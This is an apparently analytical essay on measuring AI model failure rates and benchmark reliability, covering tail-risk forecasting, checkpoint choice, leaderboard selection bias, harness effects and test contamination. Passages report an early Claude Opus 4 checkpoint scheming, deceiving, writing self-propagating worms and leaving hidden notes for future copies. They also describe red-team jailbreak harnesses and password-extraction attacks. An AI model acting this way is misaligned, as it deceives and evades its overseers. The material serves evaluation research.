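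A skilled attack can provide that evidence with less testing. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an expert team breaks 90% of the dangerous models it attacks and 10% of the acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Matching this with random prompts would take about 4,400 clean results at a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team instead broke 85% of acceptable models, its failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To measure how often the team breaks dangerous models, a developer would have to test it on models with known flaws as controls. Kaur finds that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their attackers succeed against them.

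### Independent trials and matching prompts

Both calculations assume that each trial provides new information. Similar prompts reduce the effective sample size, which raises the upper limit. If 520 prompts come from 26 templates, and the model treats all versions of a template alike, the limit is about 11% instead of 0.57%. With groups of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.1 between results in a group, the limit is about 1.1%. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into the formula gives only a rough answer and recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

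Testers also have to say what they are counting, such as prompts or replies. When Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model in 2023, it collected five replies to each of 328 prompts and found that four prompts produced at least one reply worse than a standard refusal. Kaur uses these figures to calculate a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Users receive individual replies, but Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

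*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes independence between outcomes as an assumption suited to tasks that each begin in a fresh session. The assumption does not hold for long conversations or for agents with memory and tools, where one outcome affects the next. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start may repeat the mistake for hours, so 100 clean steps in one session are much weaker evidence than 100 clean sessions.

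Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also weight test results by an operational profile, the relative frequency of each kind of task in actual use. A clean result limits the real failure rate only if we know something about how the test compares with real use, but we don't need a full operational profile. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, the real failure rate can be at most ten times the test rate. After 520 clean prompts, that is at most 5.7%. But if the test omits a kind of request that occurs in real use, no multiple is large enough to cover the difference, and this limit no longer holds.

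### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A tester who records one reply to each prompt can also miss failures because the model happened to refuse that time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They first collected one reply to each request with randomness in word choice turned off, then turned it on and collected 10,000 replies to each.

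| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when judged on single replies, but differed by ten percentage points on repeated ones. A language model scored the replies, and with 10,000 attempts an occasional scoring mistake could make a request count as harmful. The figures in the second column may therefore be somewhat too high, though scoring errors are unlikely to explain such large increases in every model.

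A precise estimate of how often a model fails on one wording of a request can also be a poor guide to other wordings. Angell and colleagues had a separate model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of a harmful reply was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst paraphrase.

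### Forecasting the worst query

These small probabilities contain information that a pass-or-fail score discards. A model that refuses 1,000 requests may have come close to complying with some of them but not with others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures in a much larger set of queries than they tested. They call a query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability.

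Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10⁸ and the highest is 1 in 10⁴. About one query in 100 reaches the first figure and about one in 1,000 reaches the second, so the exponent halves from 8 to 4 as queries become ten times as rare. If that pattern continues, the highest probability will be about 1 in 100 among 10,000 queries and about 1 in 10 among 100,000. A model that almost never failed in the test would then fail about one time in ten on at least one query in real use.

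To make such a forecast from real data, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

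They fit a and b to the ten highest scores, set S to 1/n, and solve for the score that one query in n should exceed. They then convert this score back to a probability, which is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

For their main test, they chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a language model write 100,000 queries on each. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so multiplying the probabilities of the words in the sentence gives its exact probability, however small, without repeated sampling.

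When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. So the method is usually useful, but its errors can be very large. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

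The probability of one specific sentence is a rough measure of danger, since a model could give the same instructions in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled many replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key piece of information. Their forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They also forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

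A developer can also use the forecasts to estimate the chance of at least one failure across all n uses, which may be high even if no single query is very dangerous. For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

The forecasts covered query sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking this would have been too expensive. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same distribution, whereas real attackers change their methods when a model refuses.

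### Why the forecasts err

Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the worst query tended to be cautious and were too low only 34% of the time. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, attributes this to the method, which typically over-predicts. But according to the paper, the forecast can be too low when the test set misses a rare kind of failure that occurs in real use.

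*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a fuller version of the analysis, explains where the caution comes from. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a value that about one query in 1,000 would exceed. On the logarithmic scale used for the fit, the true rate is on average closer to one in 1,800. For the tenth-highest score, the discrepancy is only about 5%. The fitted line therefore rises too steeply, and the method predicts that very high scores will appear sooner than they do.

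The shape of the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. A straight line will overshoot scores that level off towards a maximum and undershoot scores that rise faster and faster. A missing kind of query always lowers the forecast, because the line describes only the kinds in the test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of Jones and colleagues' work, compares the method to predicting how cold a lake is deep down from readings near the surface. Many lakes have a layer in which the temperature drops abruptly, and readings above it would not reveal the drop.

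Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret. Of the prompts that try to extract it, 0.32% are especially effective attacks. A random test set of 44 prompts will contain none of these about 87% of the time, while a set of 891 will contain at least one about 94% of the time. A forecast from the small set is therefore usually based only on the less effective prompts.

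They also found that forecasts were too low with real user messages. Using prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, the public collection of old chats, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, typically by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model. Those figures are for the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst, and 44 prompts is a very small test. In a related experiment with one model, they made forecasts for deployments ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't assume that the method will forecast too high, as it usually does.

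Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error for new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. But when they trained without a safeguard against raising the risk, the forecasts still improved even though the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

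### Oversampling the risky part

Sampling some groups at a higher rate, with a correction afterwards, also helps when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's traffic is risky and fails once in 1,000 uses, while the rest fails once in 1,000,000. The overall failure rate is

0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000011

or 1.1 failures per 100,000 uses. A uniform random sample of 100,000 would contain about one failure on average, and a third of such samples would contain none.

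Now suppose the tester draws 50,000 requests from the risky part and 50,000 from the rest. The risky requests should produce about 50 failures, enough to study what causes them. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester multiplies each part's failure rate by its share of traffic and adds the results. If the rest produces no failures, the estimate is 0.01 × 50/50,000 + 0.99 × 0/50,000, or 1.0 per 100,000. The standard error for the overall rate falls from about 1.05 per 100,000 with uniform sampling to 0.47.

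Most of the remaining error comes from the supposedly safe part, which is the other 99% of traffic. About 95% of the time, the 50,000 draws from it will contain no failures. A tester who takes that zero as exact will report a standard error of 0.14, which is far too small. By the rule of three, this part could still be failing at a rate of 6 per 100,000, six times the estimate for all traffic. Oversampling measures the risky part well and makes failures much easier to find, but it does not lower the upper limit on the total failure rate. It may even raise that limit, because fewer draws come from the supposedly safe part.

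Angell and colleagues apply the same idea, known as importance sampling, to a model's replies. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample replies from this unsafe version, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If the unsafe version is 2,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. If 200 of 1,000 sampled replies are harmful and each has this weight, the estimated failure rate is 200 × (1/2,000)/1,000, or one in 10,000.

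Using an unsafe version of the model to estimate the failure rate took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. But this method requires access to the model's internals, and the unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the unsafe version hardly ever produces the kinds of rare failures the original does, a sample of ordinary size will probably miss them and the estimate will be too low.

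Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the paraphrases at random, and each request had 25 versions, so nearly every paraphrase in the second group had other versions of the same request in the first. The result is therefore little evidence that the method would work on new kinds of requests.

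Reweighting cannot correct for a risky group that nobody has identified. Suppose a further 0.1% of traffic, perhaps requests in a language the testers do not read, fails once in 100 uses. This would add 1 failure per 100,000 uses and nearly double the overall rate. The 50,000 draws from the "safe" part would include about 50 of these requests, and more than half the time none would fail. The testers would then report about 1.0 per 100,000 when the true rate was 2.1.

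The rule-of-three limit of 6 per 100,000 still covers this hidden group if the tester drew the second 50,000 at random from a frame that includes it. Deployment simulation would include such requests if they appeared in the old conversations, but it cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If the frame leaves the group out, a larger sample will not reveal it, so testers have to search for it directly, for example by attacking the model in unfamiliar languages. Once they find it, they can estimate its share of traffic and sample it separately.

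## Which version of the model is tested

A failure rate describes only the version of the model that was tested, even if the prompts were well sampled, and one product name can cover many versions. OpenAI released its o1 model on 5 December 2024. For the accompanying safety report, the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) tested the released version, a checkpoint from shortly before the release, and research copies that lacked some of o1's safety training. On 17 December, it launched an improved o1, which the report does not cover. Each version could also run in many configurations.

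A result can mislead when the tester used an earlier version than the one people received, the developer tested many versions and published only the best score, or the tester ran the model in a setup that its users will not have. A larger test reduces the effect of luck on the best score, but it does not correct for testing the wrong version or using the wrong setup.

### An earlier checkpoint

OpenAI tested the released o1 for refusals, invented facts and bias. But it used a near-final checkpoint for external red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, and for the tests under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that scores too high under that framework cannot be released. METR also evaluated "an earlier checkpoint". OpenAI relied on these results on the grounds that the later changes were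 small. They made o1 better at following instructions and producing the right format, and the base model stayed the same.

This argument is weakest for the hacking tests. With 12 attempts at each challenge, the near-final checkpoint solved 46% of high-school hacking challenges, 13% of college ones and 13% of professional ones. Its predecessor, o1-preview, had solved 50%, 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, an ability it then improved in o1 before release, so the released o1 would probably have scored higher than the checkpoint in the report. OpenAI's "low" rating for cybersecurity may still have been right, because o1-preview had received the same rating with better scores. But the released model may have been better at hacking than o1-preview, and repeating the challenges on it would have been the quickest way to find out.

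OpenAI did not explain which checkpoints it had used for which tests until 19 December, two weeks after releasing o1. Until then, the new model seemed to readers to be worse than the old one at several tasks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon told them that some of the tests had used an earlier checkpoint, and that they were meant to certify that the model was not dangerous, not to show how capable it was. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that testing an earlier checkpoint defeats the purpose of the tests. He is right, because showing that a weaker model is safe does not show that a stronger one is. Mowshowitz also pointed out that OpenAI described its results as a lower bound on the risk, whereas a decision to release needs an upper bound.

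Mowshowitz had to guess which checkpoint each test used. He assumed that METR had tested the released model and that the refusal tests had used the old checkpoint, when the reverse was true. The 1989 article on the Shroud similarly did not mention that Arizona had dated only one of its two pieces. In each case, one sentence would have supplied the missing detail.

An early checkpoint can also look more dangerous than the release. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had seen. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), the model tried to write self-propagating computer worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo did not think this version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe,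 but advised Anthropic not to deploy it inside or outside the company.

Anthropic included Apollo's findings in the model's system card. The forum post *notes on claude 4 system card* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the early version was far too willing to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt, a fault the company had not yet corrected when Apollo ran its tests. Anthropic believed that this fault "largely but not entirely" accounted for the findings. The explanation is plausible, because most of Apollo's tests gave the model its goal through a system prompt, but checking it requires running Apollo's tests again on the released version. Apollo's warning also covered use inside Anthropic. Employees often work with a model for weeks before the public does, so for them an early checkpoint may be the right version to test.

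Training after an early checkpoint usually makes a model more capable and includes more safety training. Results from that checkpoint will therefore tend to understate what the released model can do and overstate how readily it misbehaves, although neither is certain. A developer who can't repeat every test on the final version can run a small subset on both versions and compare the results.

By 2026 evaluators were publishing more of these details. In May, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asked outside testers to state the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards they had used. Apollo reported its GPT-6 Astra results separately for each reasoning setting, which mattered because Astra mentioned being in a test more often at the highest setting.

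### Why the best of many scores is too high

Developers often produce dozens of versions of a model before choosing one. Suppose a company has 27 equally good versions, each with a true score of 1,200 on some test, and measures each with a standard error of 10 points. Any one version has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 1,220, so choosing it creates a bias of about 20 points even though each measurement was unbiased.

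Each additional test adds less bias than the one before. For independent measurements, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard errors too high, the best of ten 1.54, the best of 27 about 2.0 and the best of 50 about 2.25. A limit of ten private tests per company would therefore remove less than a quarter of the bias that 27 tests produce.

The same thing happens to safety results, where lower scores are better. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints that all give harmful replies to 3% of prompts, each on a different set of 1,000 prompts, the best will appear to have a rate of about 2%. The developer may sincerely believe it has found a safer version. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts would bring the estimate back to about 3%, because the luck that made it look best will not usually repeat.

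### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in games and sports. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

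1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. Many models score within a few points of one another, so a small gain can move a model up several places.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies were testing many versions on the site under invented names and publishing only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers identified 27 such versions from Meta in the period before it released its Llama 4 models by asking the anonymous models who had trained them, a method they acknowledge is approximate. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. The paper's published abstract keeps the number 27 but no longer names Meta, and adds that the provider then made one model public, which ranked second.

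To measure how much luck alone could contribute, Singh and colleagues submitted the same checkpoint of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. It scored 1052 under one name and 1069 under the other, with four other models ranked in between. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply from LMArena's organisers, objects that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. The 17-point gap is indeed consistent with noise, since each score had a margin of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 15 for the difference. But this does not answer the criticism, because a company that can discard the lower score benefits from noise. With two identical entries this noisy, it would gain about 6 points on average.

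Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. A 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, so the higher-scoring version was probably both luckier and better at pleasing the site's voters.

### Luck and real differences between versions

It is unclear how much a company could gain from 27 private tests, because the preprint by Singh and colleagues reports inconsistent results from its simulation. A summary box puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions, while the main text puts it at about 50 points for 20. Both figures cannot be right for the same simulation, since the gain should rise with the number of versions. Neither figure appears in the published abstract or in the text of the slides that Singh and colleagues prepared for the conference, although the slides still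 include the experiment with identical checkpoints.

In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers correctly object that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the versions' scores are assumed to vary. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from 10 versions implies about 65. Neither simulated figure is therefore good evidence of what Meta or anyone else gained.

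The two sides disagree less about the effect of luck alone. LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 identical versions, each with 3,000 votes, would add about 11 points. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for the same case. They multiply the standard error, 6.34 points, by √(2 ln 50), or 2.80, which is an upper limit on how many standard errors the highest of 50 scores would average above the true score. The exact average is 2.25, which would give about 14 points, closer to LMArena's estimate.

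If the versions differ in quality, much of the gain is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an example, and each version receives 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 27 versions will score about 42 points above the average version. About 38 of those points reflect a better model, and only 4 are luck. When the versions are identical, luck adds about 13 points. The winner's score is therefore more accurate when the versions differ, because the top-scoring version is more likely to be the best one.

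*Feedback on Figure 7* argues on these grounds that picking the best version is not a problem, since helping people find good models is what a benchmark is for. For a customer who will use that exact version, this is a good argument. It is less convincing for a comparison between companies. If one of them enters the best of 27 versions and another enters its only candidate, the scores partly measure how many attempts each company had. The 38 points are also an advantage with the site's voters and need not carry over to accuracy or safety. (A company that trains on the site's prompts can raise its score in another way, which is a form of contamination.)

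The argument also assumes that customers can get the version that was ranked, but Singh and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees this. If customers can't get that version, even the real part of the gain is of no use to them. In April 2025, after Meta's ranked version of Llama 4 turned out to differ from the released one, the site's organisers promised to update their policies to prevent further confusion (quoted in Willison, 2025).

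LMArena's main defence is that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If a version enters the public ranking with 3,000 votes and a score that is 11 points too high by luck, another 3,000 votes will reduce the error to about 5.5 points, provided the site counts old and new votes together. Discarding the old votes would remove the error immediately. As a compromise, when a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the organisers will label its score "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 new votes.

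Fresh votes do not make access to private testing more equal. LMArena says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Both can be true, because a university group may have only one version to submit or may not have known that it could submit more.

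### When nobody knows how many versions there were

On a benchmark with fixed questions, questions that happen to suit one version of a model will probably suit its other versions too, so the versions share much of the error in their scores. When these errors have a correlation of r, the bias from choosing the best-scoring version is multiplied by √(1 − r). In the example of 27 versions with standard errors of 10 points, a correlation of 0.56 would reduce the bias from 20 points to about 13.

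Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a model's lead over a competitor must be to remain convincing when the model was selected from several versions. Selecting from 27 related versions required the same lead as selecting from 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation they assumed between versions. This correlation is easy to get wrong. In one family of models they trained, it was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions and 0.46 for the score that determined the ranking. That score weighted two benchmarks equally, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions against 14,042, produced 91% of the score's random error.

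An outsider usually knows neither the correlation nor the number of hidden versions, so Yang and Chen ask how many versions a company could have tried before its lead stopped being convincing. On an older edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model led by 2.61 standard errors. A single model no better than its competitor would lead by that much about once in 220 tries. With 27 independent tries, the chance of at least one such lead is about 12%. Allowing for moderate correlation, Yang and Chen find that the lead would remain convincing up to a limit of 13 to 17 versions, but not with 27. A stricter calculation, which allows for errors in the other inputs, lowers the limit to eight. On a newer edition, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained convincing even with 27 hidden versions.

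Such cases are rare. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the older leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be convincing, even assuming its developer had tested only one version. Hidden selection therefore matters mainly for the few leads that would otherwise be convincing.

### The harness and the budget

Even with the right checkpoint, changing the software around the model can produce very different results. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November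 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

Astra's 100% shows that the model can solve the whole test with suitable software. Fable might also improve in a setup adapted to it, and it led by almost nine points on equal terms, so the 100% doesn't show that Astra is the better model. Neither of Astra's scores predicts how well it will perform for a customer unless the customer's software resembles one of the two setups.

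The harness matters most in long tasks, because small improvements at each step compound. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each one right 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model will finish the task about 36% of the time. If the harness lets it notice and repair half of its mistakes, it will get each step right 99% of the time and finish the task about 61% of the time. Memory has a similar effect. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves the information relevant to the task as the record of the work gets longer.

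METR's results for o1 depended heavily on the harness. With a simple harness, the model seemed weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already public. After METR adapted the harness, for example by adding a choice between six options at each step, o1 did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. Even then, METR judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, such as failures to use the tools correctly. Mowshowitz reasonably concluded that modest changes to the software could raise o1's performance well above the published result.

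The computing budget can matter as much. Language models process text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and testers usually cap the number a model may use. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the cap in its simulated hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so that result is a lower limit on what the model can do, and an attacker with more money could expect to do better.

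The number of attempts is also part of the budget. OpenAI's hacking tests counted a challenge as solved if o1 succeeded in any of 12 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would solve 46% of challenges under this rule, the same as o1's score on the high-school set. Whether 5% or 46% better describes the model depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone breaking into a computer may be able to try 12 times with little risk, whereas a company that lets an agent edit its accounts needs it to succeed the first time. OpenAI recommends also reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $10 and works one time in 20, a success costs about $200, which may be cheap for a criminal.

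### Matching the setup to the claim

It is sometimes right to test a version of a model that users will never have, such as OpenAI's research copies of o1. If a model refuses to answer questions about weapons, a tester can't tell how much it knows, and someone may later find a way around the refusals. Measuring that knowledge requires a version that does not refuse, though the tester still needs the version users will get to measure how well the refusals work.

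The first three rows of the table follow OpenAI's advice to outside testers. OpenAI leaves open how to test a model's tendency to misbehave, so the last row draws on its separate work on deployment simulation.

| Claim | Suitable setup | Error from an unsuitable setup |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain task | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have | A weak harness or small budget makes the model look less able |
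| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a set of harnesses fixed in advance | Differences in software look like differences between models |
| The safeguards stop attackers | The safeguards under test, against the strongest credible attack within a stated budget | A feeble attack makes the safeguards look stronger |
| Users will meet a behaviour at a certain rate | The released version in the real product, with its usual system prompt and tools | The rate may be wrong in either direction |

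A mismatch of the kind in the last row probably caused the deployment simulation's poor forecast of calculator hacking for GPT-5.4.

For the safeguards row, the attacker's software matters as well as the defender's. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak into every stage of a long task. A test that used only single prompts might not have shown how useful the attack would be in practice. OpenAI adds that too large a budget can have the opposite effect, making an attack look more likely or more severe than it would be from the attackers in question.

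A shared harness can still favor one company's models. OpenAI suggests Codex as a possible common harness for comparing coding agents from different companies, and asks testers to use it at least as a baseline for OpenAI's own models. Codex is a sensible choice for measuring those models, since many customers use them through it. But OpenAI built Codex around its own models, so it may suit them better than a rival's, and a comparison is safer if every model runs in several harnesses. METR uses a small set of general-purpose harnesses. It also re-estimated older models in January 2026, which kept a change of testing software from looking like progress in AI.

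## Contamination of samples and of test questions

A tester can pick the right version of a model, run it in the right setup and still get a misleading score because the test questions and their answers were in the model's training data. Archaeologists face a similar problem when older or newer carbon gets into an object they are dating. In both fields, contamination means foreign material that changes a measurement.

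Contamination adds foreign material to a sample, but a sample can be heterogeneous without it. A debased Roman coin contains only the metal the mint used, even if that metal is unevenly spread. Linen with candle wax on it contains carbon that the flax plant never took in. Uneven contamination also makes a sample heterogeneous. A cloth with wax on one corner will give different radiocarbon dates in different places, and a model that has seen a test's algebra questions but not its geometry questions will look better at algebra than it is.

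### Cleaning the Shroud samples

Old cloth picks up carbon from soil, smoke, wax and hands. The standard treatment is three baths. An acid bath dissolves carbonates, an alkali bath removes humic acids from decayed plants, and a second acid bath removes carbon dioxide that the alkali has absorbed from the air. Harsher baths remove more contamination but also more of the sample. Zurich's first piece of the mummy linen, one of the controls, fell apart during treatment.

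Nobody knew how contaminated the Shroud samples were, so each laboratory divided its piece and cleaned the parts in different ways. The table lists the twelve dates that Damon and colleagues published, grouped by cleaning method.

| Laboratory | Treatment | Dates (years BP) |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Acid, alkali, acid | 606, 701 |
| Arizona | Detergents, dilute acid and hot ethanol | 591, 690 |
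| Oxford | Petroleum ether, then acid, alkali, acid | 795 |
| Oxford | The same, followed by bleach | 730, 745 |
| Zurich | Ultrasonic bath only | 733 |
| Zurich | Ultrasonic bath, then weak acid, alkali, acid | 639, 722 |
| Zurich | Ultrasonic bath, then hot, strong acid, alkali, acid | 635, 679 |

Damon and colleagues found no significant difference in dates between cleaning methods at any of the laboratories. If later carbon had made ancient linen look medieval, harsher cleaning should have removed some of that carbon and given older dates. Zurich's most thoroughly cleaned pieces instead came out slightly younger than the piece that had only an ultrasonic bath, and Arizona's two methods differed by 13 years on average.

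This evidence is useful but incomplete. Each date had an error of 30 to 65 years, so the comparison could miss a small effect. It would also miss a contaminant that every treatment left in place, such as one chemically bonded to the linen.

### How much later carbon it would take

The amount of contamination needed to make first-century linen look medieval is easy to calculate. Let F be a sample's carbon-14 as a fraction of the natural level in 1950. A radiocarbon age of t years corresponds to F = e^(−t/8033), where laboratories use 8,033 by convention. First-century linen, at about 2,000 radiocarbon years, has an F of 0.780, and the Shroud's 689 years gives 0.918. If a share x of the carbon dates from around 1950, then

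x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0.780 = 0.918, so x ≈ 0.63

About 63% of the carbon left after cleaning would have to be foreign. Gove's figure was 64%, and he said he had seen far less contamination than that when he looked at Arizona's sample before it was cleaned. Older contamination contains less carbon-14, so more of it would be needed. For carbon from 1532, when a fire damaged the Shroud, Gove put the share at 86%, while the equation above gives roughly 80%.

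Carbon from the early 1960s is an exception, because nuclear tests had nearly doubled the carbon-14 in the air. Even so, about an eighth of the carbon in the cleaned samples would have to come from those few years. Petroleum products such as paraffin wax contain no carbon-14 and would make the cloth look older.

Much less contamination would explain the disagreement between the laboratories. For linen with a true age of 750 years (Oxford's average) to be dated at 646 (Arizona's), about 13% of the carbon would have to date from around 1950, or slightly more than 1% from the early 1960s. Thirteen per cent is still a lot to survive cleaning, but chance could account for part of the gap. Walsh and Schwalbe's suggestion that the laboratories removed contamination unevenly is therefore a plausible explanation for the spread, though it does not support a first-century date.

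By the same equation, contamination shifts the dates of very old material much more. Adding 1% of modern carbon to 2,000-year-old linen makes it look only about 22 years younger. A 40,000-year-old bone has less than 0.7% of its original carbon-14 left, so the same contamination more than doubles the amount and makes the bone look about 33,000 years old.

This happened with two Neanderthal bones from Vindija Cave in Croatia. In the late 1990s laboratories dated them to about 28,000 and 29,000 radiocarbon years, which suggested that Neanderthals had survived there long after modern humans reached Europe. In 2006 researchers filtered small molecules out of the bone protein and obtained dates of about 32,000. In 2017 researchers isolated a single amino acid that is common in bone protein and rare elsewhere, and the dates rose above 40,000. Contamination with 2% to 3% modern carbon would have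 been enough to produce the original dates.

### How answers reach a model

Most benchmarks are on public websites, where developers also get training text, so test questions can leak into a model's training data. This can happen in pretraining, when the model learns from a huge body of text, or in post-training, when the developer trains it further on chosen examples and tasks.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked test questions in four base models, which are models released after pretraining. They gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, though neither was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with the official solutions.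 It also copied a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval.

The evidence for leaks in post-training is less direct. Qin and colleagues ran the agent Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks. On 9 of 63 tasks, it stated rules that appeared only in the hidden scoring tests, while its predecessor did so on one. When separately asked to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a tune, it included the four vocal ranges that the scorer checked, though the task never mentioned them. Harmony textbooks give standard vocal ranges, so ordinary knowledge might explain that example, but it is less likely to explain the increase from one task to nine.

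Developers can remove exact copies of test questions from their training data, but paraphrases and translations are harder to find. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) tested whether such near-copies raise scores, using new programming tasks with four answer choices. The right choice depended on an arbitrary fact that no model could work out. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared them. Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points over the 25% expected from guessing. The gain was nearly as large when Singh reworded the tasks, and was still 3 to 6 points when their structure changed.

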